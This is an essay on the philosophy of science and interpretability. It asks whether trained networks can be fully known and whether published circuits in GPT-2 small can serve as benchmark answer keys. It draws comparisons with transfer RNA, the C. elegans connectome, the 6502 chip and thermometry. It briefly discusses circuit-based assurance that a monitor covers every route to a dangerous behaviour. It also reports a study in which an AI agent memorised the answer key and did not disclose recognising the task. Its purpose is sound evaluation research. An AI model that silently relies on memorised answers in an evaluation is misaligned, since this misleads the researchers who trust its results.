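Nobody can test every set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, so some claims about circuits can't be verified in practice. Some historians and sociologists of science see a more general obstacle, which is that an object under study keeps acquiring new properties as research goes on, so nobody ever knows it completely. If this is true of trained networks, more computing power won't make a complete explanation possible, and any claim to have fully reverse-engineered a network is mistaken.

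### Targets and tools

In *On the Possible Transformation and Vanishment of Epistemic Objects*, Rheinberger (2016), a historian of biology, distinguishes what researchers study from what they use to study it. He calls the target of research an epistemic object. It is underdetermined, meaning that researchers can't yet say exactly what it is. A technical object, such as an instrument or a laboratory procedure, is settled enough for them to rely on. Whether an object is epistemic or technical depends on its role at the time. As Rheinberger wrote in *Experimental Systems* (2004), a research object can become part of the equipment, and vice versa.

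Transfer RNA played both roles. It is a small molecule that carries amino acids to the place where a cell assembles them into proteins. Paul Zamecnik's group at Massachusetts General Hospital was not looking for transfer RNA when it began using rat liver in 1945 to study how the metabolism of cancer cells differs from that of healthy ones. Cancer cells and healthy cells made proteins at different speeds, but this difference gave the group no ideas for further experiments. The group instead followed up a control experiment, which showed that building proteins requires a supply of energy.

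In the mid-1950s Zamecnik tested, as a side project, whether his cell extracts could also make nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA. He ran a parallel check with radioactive amino acids and found, to his surprise, that some of them had stuck to a small RNA molecule. He had seen this RNA before and had taken it for a breakdown product of a larger one, a contaminant he couldn't get rid of. Now it became the object of research. Once biochemists knew that it carries amino acids and matches them to the genetic message, they used it to work out the genetic code, and one of them called it the "Rosetta stone".

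Biochemists started using transfer RNA as a tool once they knew its major features, long before they fully understood it. According to Rheinberger, its unusual biochemistry kept researchers busy for three decades. An incomplete explanation can therefore be good enough to build on if the parts people rely on are right. Modular addition is a similar case, though Rheinberger doesn't make the comparison. Nanda and colleagues used their account of how a network does modular addition to track grokking before anyone could explain how the neurons multiply. This gap did little harm because their measurements relied on the frequencies, which later revisions kept.

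Rheinberger also asks how research objects disappear. In the early 1930s, Ernst Caspari, a student of the zoologist Alfred Kühn, transplanted tissue from normal flour moths into a red-eyed mutant, and the mutant's eyes turned black. Kühn and Caspari inferred that a substance was spreading from the transplant and called it a hormone. After years of purification, the substance turned out to be a modified amino acid, which the mutant couldn't make because one of its enzymes was defective. The hormone then disappeared as a research object, replaced by one step in a long chain of genes and enzymes.

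The explanation of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small may also need revision, if Ahmad and colleagues are right that some of them always oppose the name movers instead of taking over their role after an ablation.

Most research objects fade away more quietly, as researchers turn to something that looks more promising. For example, Zamecnik's group neither refuted nor explained the difference between healthy and cancerous cells that it started from. So when researchers stop publishing about a circuit, that is weak evidence that anyone has finished explaining it.

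### Objects that lack "completeness of being"

In *Objectual practice*, the sociologist of science Knorr Cetina builds a stronger thesis on Rheinberger's work. She compares everyday objects to closed boxes, and objects of knowledge to open drawers whose folders go back without end into a dark closet. She argues that objects of knowledge lack "completeness of being" because they continually acquire new properties and change the ones they have, so researchers can never fully attain them.

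Knorr Cetina's main example is a detector for an experiment in particle physics. For years the detector circulates among physicists as simulations, calculations, design drawings, prototypes and reports, each of which captures only part of it. She argues that even the finished detector is just one more partial version. Usually only some of its parts work at any one time. It depends on computers and remote controls outside it, and while it runs it sits behind lead walls where nobody can reach it. Its experts also know its faults and what it should have become but didn't.

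Computer programs are another of her examples. Programmers keep rewriting a program and releasing it in numbered versions, so one name covers a series of different objects.

We can set out her argument in three steps:

1. An object of research keeps gaining new properties and changing its old ones.
2. Researchers only ever have partial versions of it, even when it is officially finished.
3. So nobody can ever know it completely.

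The arguments below for and against treating a network as such an object are extrapolations from the work of Rheinberger and Knorr Cetina, who were not writing about trained networks.

### Whether a trained network is such an object

A trained network doesn't seem to be an object that keeps changing. Its weights are a finite list of numbers that stay the same after training. Anyone with the file can copy it exactly and record every activation on any input. The weights of GPT-2 small didn't change while researchers extended its published circuit from 26 parts to 89. Commercial models are closer to Knorr Cetina's computer programs, since a company can replace the weights and keep the product's name. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying which weights a claim is about.

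Researchers keep discovering new properties of a model even though its file doesn't change. They found GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys" by testing new inputs, and they found dozens of parts missing from its circuit by asking a new question, about the model's mistakes. In another model, researchers changed the account of a "previous token head" by using a new unit of analysis.

Researchers will never run out of new inputs to test. GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{4{,}814}$ inputs of full length. The weights determine what the network does with each input, but no one can work out what that is without doing the computation.

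The claim that researchers only have partial versions fits explanations of networks better than it fits networks. Circuit diagrams, attribution graphs and replacement models all omit parts of the network, whereas the weight file is complete. A network also lacks the features that make the detector seem unfinished, because the whole network runs at once and a researcher can stop it at any step and inspect any value. The claim is doubtful even for the detector, because engineers can think of improvements to nearly anything they build, including complete objects such as a finished bridge.

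A realist, who thinks that things have their properties whether or not anyone knows about them, would object that Knorr Cetina confuses an object with our knowledge of it. The supposed Clock network, for example, already had its disc at the end of training, and only the explanation changed when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in 2025. Knorr Cetina can't easily answer that she was talking only about explanations, because she describes research objects as having an "unfolding ontology" and insists that the changes in the detector belong to the real thing.

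The best reply on her behalf is that circuit researchers study how a network does something, such as identify indirect objects, rather than the weight file itself. They define that target by choosing inputs, a score and a set of parts. Which parts are relevant also depends on the question, as with the constant component K in the small network with a switch. So when researchers change the question, they change what they are studying, and there is no final list of questions.

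This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Knorr Cetina's. As Craver and Kaplan argue, the question determines which details are relevant. An explanation could in principle include all of those details. For example, ARC's calculation of the error rate of its 10-parameter network will remain correct whatever new questions people ask. Asking why training produced those particular weights would call for a different explanation, which could itself be complete or incomplete.

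Rheinberger's version of the idea is easier to accept, partly because it claims less. In a longer essay also titled *Experimental Systems*, he argues that an experimental arrangement stops being a research system as soon as people know exactly what it produces. It then becomes a facility for producing standards or copies, or a component of someone else's experiment. On this account, it is true by definition that nobody fully understands a research object, but this doesn't imply that any particular network has to remain one.

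### A worm with a known wiring diagram

Biologists tried to record every connection in an animal's nervous system long before anyone could read every weight in an artificial network. They chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil worm about a millimetre long. For *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues sliced worms into sections about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the sections through an electron microscope and traced the nerve fibres, mostly by hand, through about 8,000 prints.

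The worm has 302 neurons. White and colleagues described about 5,000 chemical synapses (where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another), 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links) and 2,000 connections to muscles. The project took 15 years (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Its leader, Sydney Brenner, liked to tell sceptics, "There are no other wires, we know *all* the wires!"

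The map let biologists explain some behaviours. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston picked out neurons that looked like touch sensors and killed them with a laser, and the worms became less sensitive to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The sensors in the head connect to the circuit for moving backwards and those in the tail to the circuit for moving forwards, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it. Most of the wiring in the head was much harder to interpret, because a signal can get from almost any neuron there to any other in a few steps.

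The map also needed revising. White and colleagues had pieced it together from several worms, one of them male, and were reasonably confident that it was substantially correct. But Varshney, Chen and colleagues called the published diagrams "neither accurate nor complete and self-consistent" in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011). They combined the old data with new images. According to *Functional Connectomics from Data* (2017), their diagram has 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 connections to muscles among 279 neurons. Varshney and colleagues warned that it was still incomplete, partly because gap junctions are hard to identify in electron micrographs.

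In 2019 another team, led by Steven Cook, published new maps of both sexes, for which it re-annotated the old prints of the hermaphrodite. OpenWorm's *Cook et al. 2019* lists the main corrections to the 1986 map:

- The original team had confused the fibres of two neurons, DVB and PVT, and switched another pair partway along the body.
- Three types of motor neuron became interneurons, which connect other neurons, and three types of interneuron became motor neurons.
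- The new team couldn't confirm some of the muscle connections in the original.
- The original had no data for the nerve cords along much of the worm's sides.

*A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* counts 2,194 directed chemical connections between neurons in the map by Varshney and colleagues and 3,565 in Cook's newer map, an increase of 62 percent with only one more neuron.

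Scott Emmons, who worked on the 2019 maps, has described the original 1986 map in very different ways. In his 2015 history, he reported that biologists had checked its tracings against fluorescent neurons in living worms and found a single error. After the 2019 study, he told The Scientist, "We just had fragments of the worm's wiring" (*Biologists Create New Maps of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons*). The remarks conflict less than they seem to, because a fluorescent neuron shows where its fibres run but not all the connections they make. But OpenWorm lists two mix-ups between fibres, so the check may have missed at least one.

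A realist can accept all of these revisions, because the worms in the photographs were dead and could not have gained connections between 1986 and 2019.

### From wiring to signals

White and colleagues had expected the wiring to differ from the connections that matter in a living worm. They noted that some peptides (short chains of amino acids that neurons use as signals) act at a distance from where a neuron releases them. An electron micrograph may show no synapse for such signals.

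Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this difference in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light activates a single neuron while a fluorescent protein reveals the activity of the others. They held 113 worms still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds, which gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, activating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The signal could travel directly or through other neurons.

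They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram, with the sign of each connection (whether it excites or inhibits) estimated from gene activity. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the agreement across all pairs was poor. $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was below 0. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the known connections to their measurements, without allowing new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor.

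Signals that bypass the wiring explain part of the gap. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three other types of neuron, but all three responded strongly. The responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that can't properly release peptides and some other long-range signals. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons in which one responded to the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and they think the true number is higher.

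Some of the disagreement could come from the simulation, which relies on assumptions about how quickly and strongly neurons respond. The engineered worms were also less active than wild ones. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on a simulation. In the same month, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presented a map of peptide signalling, in effect a second wiring diagram for the same animal.

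The worm example supports Knorr Cetina less when we extend it to artificial networks. Some of the worm's channels of communication don't show up in photographs of synapses, whereas every route between components of a trained network follows from its weights and architecture, which researchers have. A circuit diagram can omit a route, but researchers can go back to the network and look for it.

Learning what the worm's neurons do has taken much longer than mapping their connections, and this is the part of its history that carries over to neural networks. Almost 40 years after the first map, Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the functions of 26 of the 46 interneuron classes are still largely unknown.

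### A microprocessor that engineers already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, as it started up three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*). They had no missing data, because the simulation covers all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and recorded the state of each one at every moment. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' findings against that knowledge.

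First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Other transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails to start if it needs one that is missing. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to infer that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

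Other methods produced true, false and unhelpful results. Five transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none had any direct connection with it. A test of whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another correctly showed that the chip's registers (small stores of data) influence its accumulator (which holds the results of calculations). In *Pitfall*, however, the same test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors picked out patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them did little to explain how the chip processes information.

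Even with complete data and unlimited experiments, none of this came close to what students of electrical engineering learn, which is that transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic.

The chip is also the clearest counterexample to the idea that nobody can fully know a research object. Engineers know what each module does, how its outputs depend on its inputs and where it is on the silicon. The chip has played both of Rheinberger's roles. It began as a tool for running programs and became a research object when a team of enthusiasts dissolved its casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed the connections. Jonas and Kording then used the reconstruction as a tool for testing other methods. A defender of Knorr Cetina could point out that people can still ask new questions about the chip, such as how it wears out, but the answers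 wouldn't change the account of how it adds two numbers.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small resembles the Donkey Kong transistor. It was labeled a "negative name mover" on the basis of a single task, but it suppresses copied words of all sorts. Still, this criticism applies less to circuit research than to the chip experiments. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Circuit researchers can come fairly close to that by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. They can also replace a component's output with a value of their choosing, which reveals more about its role than removing the component does.

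In another way their task is harder. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years and built it from modules they understood. Nobody designed the algorithm inside a trained language model, and it may not divide into modules nearly as neatly. The chip therefore proves only that people can completely understand a complicated computing device that someone planned. Jonas and Kording advise neuroscientists to try their methods on systems like the chip, where they can check the answer, before trusting those methods on a brain.

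## Whether a circuit description can serve as a fixed standard

Jonas and Kording could check their methods on the 6502 chip because engineers already knew how it works. Circuit researchers want to check their methods on language models in the same way, and some have used published circuits to do so. They are using the circuit as a fixed standard, which means they treat it as correct and unchanging and score other results against it.

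A circuit description could serve as a standard in three ways. Researchers could check the results of automatic circuit-finding methods against it. They could also use it as a baseline for comparing models, as Chhabra and colleagues did when they measured how fine-tuning changed the heads of the indirect-object circuit. Finally, a developer could use it to support an assurance, such as the claim that a model has only one route to some dangerous behaviour and that a monitor covers it.

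The case against using published circuits this way is as follows:

1. A fixed standard must be correct about what it covers.
2. It must be determinate, so that any two people would use it to give a result the same score.
3. It must be stable, so that a new research method doesn't alter it.
4. It must be independent of the methods it scores.
5. Published circuits in trained language models fail at least one of these conditions.
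6. So published circuits can't be fixed standards.

The conditions are not equally important for all three uses. A comparison of two models can still be valid if an error affects both in the same way, but a single omission can invalidate an assurance.

### Published circuits as answer keys

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced the ACDC search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and tested it on circuits that other researchers had mostly found by hand. They measured how well ACDC separated the connections in each published circuit from the rest of the network's connections. For the circuit that completes a phrase with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had also found all 68.

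Conmy and colleagues warned that their "ground truth" was not fully reliable, because the people who reported the circuits had probably included unnecessary connections and missed important ones. For example, if a method found all 89 parts of the extended indirect-object circuit, 63 of them would count as wrong when scored against the published circuit.

The key also isn't independent of ACDC, which automates the patching experiments that researchers had used to find the circuits. A component that patching tends to miss will probably be absent from both the key and ACDC's output, so the comparison won't count it as an error. The comparison did reveal one weakness in ACDC. When it searched for connections that preserve the right name's lead, it missed the heads that lower that lead, which Wang and colleagues had included.

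Other descriptions of the work can leave out these caveats. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for both tasks. Conmy and colleagues had not claimed that the published circuits were complete or that ACDC recovered all of them.

### An agent scored against human explanations

An answer key can also contain descriptions of what each part does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and had it design experiments to work out their roles. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the human researchers' descriptions. The agent agreed with the humans fairly often, but only about as often as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered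 in one pass.

Some of the disagreements cast doubt on the answer key. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the model on 150 examples of general text, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label still has some basis, since a head that chose positions at random would do this much less often. The label also came from work on indirect objects, so it may fit the head better on those sentences. But it doesn't specify which inputs it covers, so nobody can use it to decide whether an agent that describes the head differently is wrong.

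Memorisation is a further problem. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without letting it run experiments, and it listed heads by layer and number and gave their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During the main test Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published names, so a reader of its answers could easily have missed that it already knew about the circuit.

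The researchers tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing shuffled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy barely changed until shuffled values made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then fell substantially. The fall suggests that the agent was using the evidence, because noise would not have affected answers recalled from memory. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, since the agent may have recalled the answers or recognised the pattern despite the noise. Either way, a published answer key is no longer independent of any model whose training data includes it.

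Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They define the distance between two heads as

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{attend}}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{\text{copy}}}\right)$$

where each JSD (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) compares the model's predictions before and after an exchange. The first term comes from exchanging the weights that determine where the heads attend, and the second from exchanging those that determine what they copy. A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group.

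On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. For four of the circuits, AI-generated groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the human ones. The exception was the Pythia-160M circuit, which contains the doubtful previous-token head. With only one such case, this could be a coincidence.

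Haklay and colleagues call this a proof of concept. It evaluates how an agent groups the heads, but not whether the agent's descriptions are right. It could also count heads as similar only because they have little effect. For example, swapping two backup heads might change very little while the name movers are working, even if the two heads do different things.

### Networks with a known mechanism

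Researchers can avoid an unreliable standard by choosing the mechanism first and building a network to carry it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program sorts a list of numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one and then moving it to the matching position.

The networks that Tracr produces are unlike trained ones, partly because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. It stored each target position as a single number instead of using a separate slot for each possible position, so the program no longer described the network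 exactly.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits. During training they swapped activations between inputs and required the network to respond as the known circuit would. They also penalised any change in the output when they swapped activations outside the circuit. Without that penalty, parts outside the circuit affected the output, so the known circuit would not have described the network correctly. On these networks, ACDC clearly beat another search method, Subnetwork Probing, a difference that tests on hand-found circuits had not shown.

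Even these circuits depend on the choice of ablation. Under mean ablation, only parts inside the circuit affect the output, but under zero ablation some parts outside it do too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Their training method may explain this, because it lets parts outside the circuit contribute a constant, as component K did in the small network with a switch.

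A designer can also be wrong about their own network. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network whose weights its staff had set by hand to compute MD5, a function that scrambles text into a 16-byte code, and check the code against a stored value. A student named Alex identified the function by examining 32 repeating blocks of layers and comparing the network's values with those of known functions. He also found that the network computed the wrong code for inputs longer than 32 characters.

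The error was in how the network stored the input's length. A 48-character input has 384 bits, which should be stored in two bytes as 128 and 1 (128 + 1 × 256), but the network put 384 in the first byte and 0 in the second. Alex reported this and learned that the designers hadn't intended it. "This network computes MD5" was therefore a correct key only for short inputs, even though the designers had chosen every weight.

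Korznikov and colleagues' sparse language model has known units but no known circuit. In the layer they tested, exactly 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at each position, and the layer's output is the sum of their contributions. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on this layer and measured how closely the learned features matched the neurons' output directions. The average similarity was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The autoencoder did worse even though Korznikov and colleagues had given it the right number of features and the right number active at once.

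The transcoder had an advantage because it has the same form as the layer it was imitating. But it still performed better when the researchers changed how many of its features could be active, so this advantage is less likely to explain the result. The model has only five layers and writes children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues say a model this small cannot represent features for abstract reasoning.

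Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a method can fail for reasons specific to the artificial network. In Conmy and colleagues' tests, ACDC did badly on two compiled networks when it replaced activations with those from altered inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Gupta and colleagues suspect that some gradient-based methods did badly on *InterpBench* because its training procedure leaves very small gradients.

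### Scoring circuits without a key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mostly does without an answer key. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ask each search method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them, and compute the faithfulness of each:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is how far the right answer leads the answer that would be right for the altered input. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the whole network and $\emptyset$ the network with everything ablated. The first score, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, so it is higher for methods that find parts that help performance. The second, CMD, is the area between that curve and the line $f = 1$, so it is higher when the circuit's performance departs from the network's in either direction.

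Circuits that outperform the network improve a method's CPR but worsen its CMD. Suppose a method's circuits score 1.2 at every size up to half the network and 1 at larger sizes. Its CPR is 1.1 and its CMD is 0.1, whereas a method that matches the network at every size has a CPR of 1 and the ideal CMD of 0.

Mueller and colleagues also included one model with a planted circuit for identifying indirect objects, so their results show whether methods that succeed on a built network also succeed on trained ones. On the planted circuit, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

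| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted circuit, so a researcher who had used the planted circuit to choose a method would have rejected the best one for GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it tests connections one at a time and because, being slow, it was run on fewer examples. EAP-IG did well on all three networks, so planted circuits have some use as tests, but a method's success or failure on them doesn't reliably predict how it will do on other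 networks.

MIB scores are well defined because everyone uses the same inputs and formula. The final scores come from a private test set to discourage overfitting, and for the indirect-object task this set contains new names and objects. But MIB ablates components by inserting values from altered inputs, and search methods that do the same score better, as Mueller and colleagues expected. An average can also hide failures on individual sentences, as it did for the published indirect-object circuit.

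A second part of MIB tests how well methods find where a model stores the variables of a proposed algorithm, so the algorithm serves as the standard for judging the methods. One such algorithm adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. No method found much evidence of a carry variable, and results for Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no such variable, in which case the low scores would reflect an error in the proposed algorithm rather than poor methods.

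*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved performance on this second part in a contest based on the benchmark. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that some of this improvement may come from the functions doing part of the computation themselves.

### How thermometry managed without a standard

Scientists who wanted to measure temperature also began with no known correct values to check their readings against. Thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on philosopher of science Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, gives an example in which a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees while one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. The boiling point also took work to establish as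 a standard. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to bring some order to thermometry.

Chang's solution is epistemic iteration, in which researchers provisionally accept an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then use what they have learned to improve it. He illustrates this with a problem Fahrenheit had when measuring the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. The vessel's temperature affects the result, so the vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experiment is supposed to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

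We can write each new reading as

$$r_{n+1} = (1-w)\,T + w\,r_n$$

where $T$ is the temperature the mixture would have without the vessel's influence, $r_n$ is the vessel's starting temperature, and $w$ is the vessel's share of the total heat capacity. If $T$ is 50, $w$ is 0.2 and the vessel starts at 40, the readings are 48, 49.6 and 49.92. The error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time, although nobody knew $T$ in advance. But if $w$ were 1, every reading would simply repeat the first guess.

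When a circuit is used as an answer key, new results can agree with it even if it is wrong, because researchers tuned their methods until they reproduced it or because the methods have memorised it. Repeated revision of the key works only when each round adds evidence that doesn't depend on the current version. Haklay and colleagues' agent provided such evidence when its experiments on head 2.6 led them to question the label they were scoring it against.

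According to NYU's notes, Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. Enrichment refines a standard without rejecting it, and self-correction changes the standard's claims. Extending the indirect-object circuit to 89 parts mostly enriched it. The discovery that a "negative name mover" suppresses copied words of all kinds is closer to self-correction, because it replaced a description that was too narrow.

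*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* raises a difficulty for extending Chang's account to other measurements. It argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. The meaning of "the circuit for identifying indirect objects" is also unsettled unless researchers specify the inputs, score and units. This is easier than settling what makes a life good, so the comparison with temperature seems fair once they have done it.

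Agreeing on a procedure still doesn't show that it measures the right thing. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, distinguish standardisation from coordination, which links a procedure to the property it is supposed to measure. MIB has largely standardised the scoring of circuits, but coordination remains an open problem because we don't yet know whether a high score means that a method has found the parts the network uses.

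### How geneticists revise a reference

The human reference genome shows how a standard can stay useful while being revised. Geneticists use this shared DNA sequence to describe where a person's DNA differs from it. Its maintainers publish numbered versions, such as GRCh37 in 2009 and GRCh38 in 2013. The same piece of DNA can have a different position in each version, so geneticists state which one they used. Software can convert most positions between versions, but some have no counterpart.

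In 2022 a research consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, apart from the Y chromosome, which was absent from the cells it used. The sequence had about 3.055 billion letters, nearly 200 million of them new, and corrected errors in earlier versions. A complete Y chromosome followed in 2023. Many laboratories still used GRCh38, an earlier version, because they had years of results tied to it. Geneticists had used incomplete versions productively for two decades, much as biochemists used transfer RNA as a tool in experiments before they fully understood it.

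Circuit researchers could number the versions of a circuit description, as is done for the reference genome, but converting results between versions would be harder. Every version of the genome uses the same four letters, so most positions in an old version have an equivalent in the new one. A circuit made of attention heads has no such equivalent in a circuit made of learned features. Researchers could convert results after a correction or refinement, but they might have to rerun the experiments if the new version used different units.

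### A versioned standard and its cost

A published circuit could therefore serve as a standard with a date and a stated scope. Its entry would name the exact weights, inputs, score, units and ablation method, and list known gaps and the methods used to find the circuit. For example, the 26-head circuit might be version 1 of an account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and the 89-part circuit version 2. A researcher could then report agreement with version 1 without implying that it is complete. From the list of methods, readers could also see when a search is being scored against a circuit found by methods that miss the same parts.

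The main objection is that scores would stop being comparable over time. Suppose one search method returns exactly the 26 published parts (version 1) and another returns all 89 (version 2). Scored against version 1, all of the first method's parts are correct, but only 29 percent of the second's are. Scoring against version 2 reverses their ranking, because the second method then matches the circuit exactly while the first finds only 29 percent of it.

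Researchers can solve part of this problem by saving the circuits that each method returns and rescoring them whenever the key changes, which takes little work if the units stay the same. The reversed ranking is also useful information, because freezing version 1 would have kept the scores comparable but continued to reward a method for missing 63 parts. The problem remains when the units change or when researchers have published only their scores. Frequent revisions would also make it hard to tell whether methods are improving, so it would be sensible to revise the key rarely and keep old versions available.

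Part of the standard can stay fixed, because the results of specified interventions on fixed weights don't depend on the units used to describe the network. A benchmark could test how well methods predict a private set of these results, but it would cover only the interventions its designers thought to include.

Versioning works less well for assurance. If researchers discover a second route to a dangerous behaviour, they can add it to version 2 of the circuit and rescore their search methods, but a developer who released the model because version 1 contained only one route can't undo what the model has already done. The developer needs evidence before release that no other route exists, which versioning doesn't provide.
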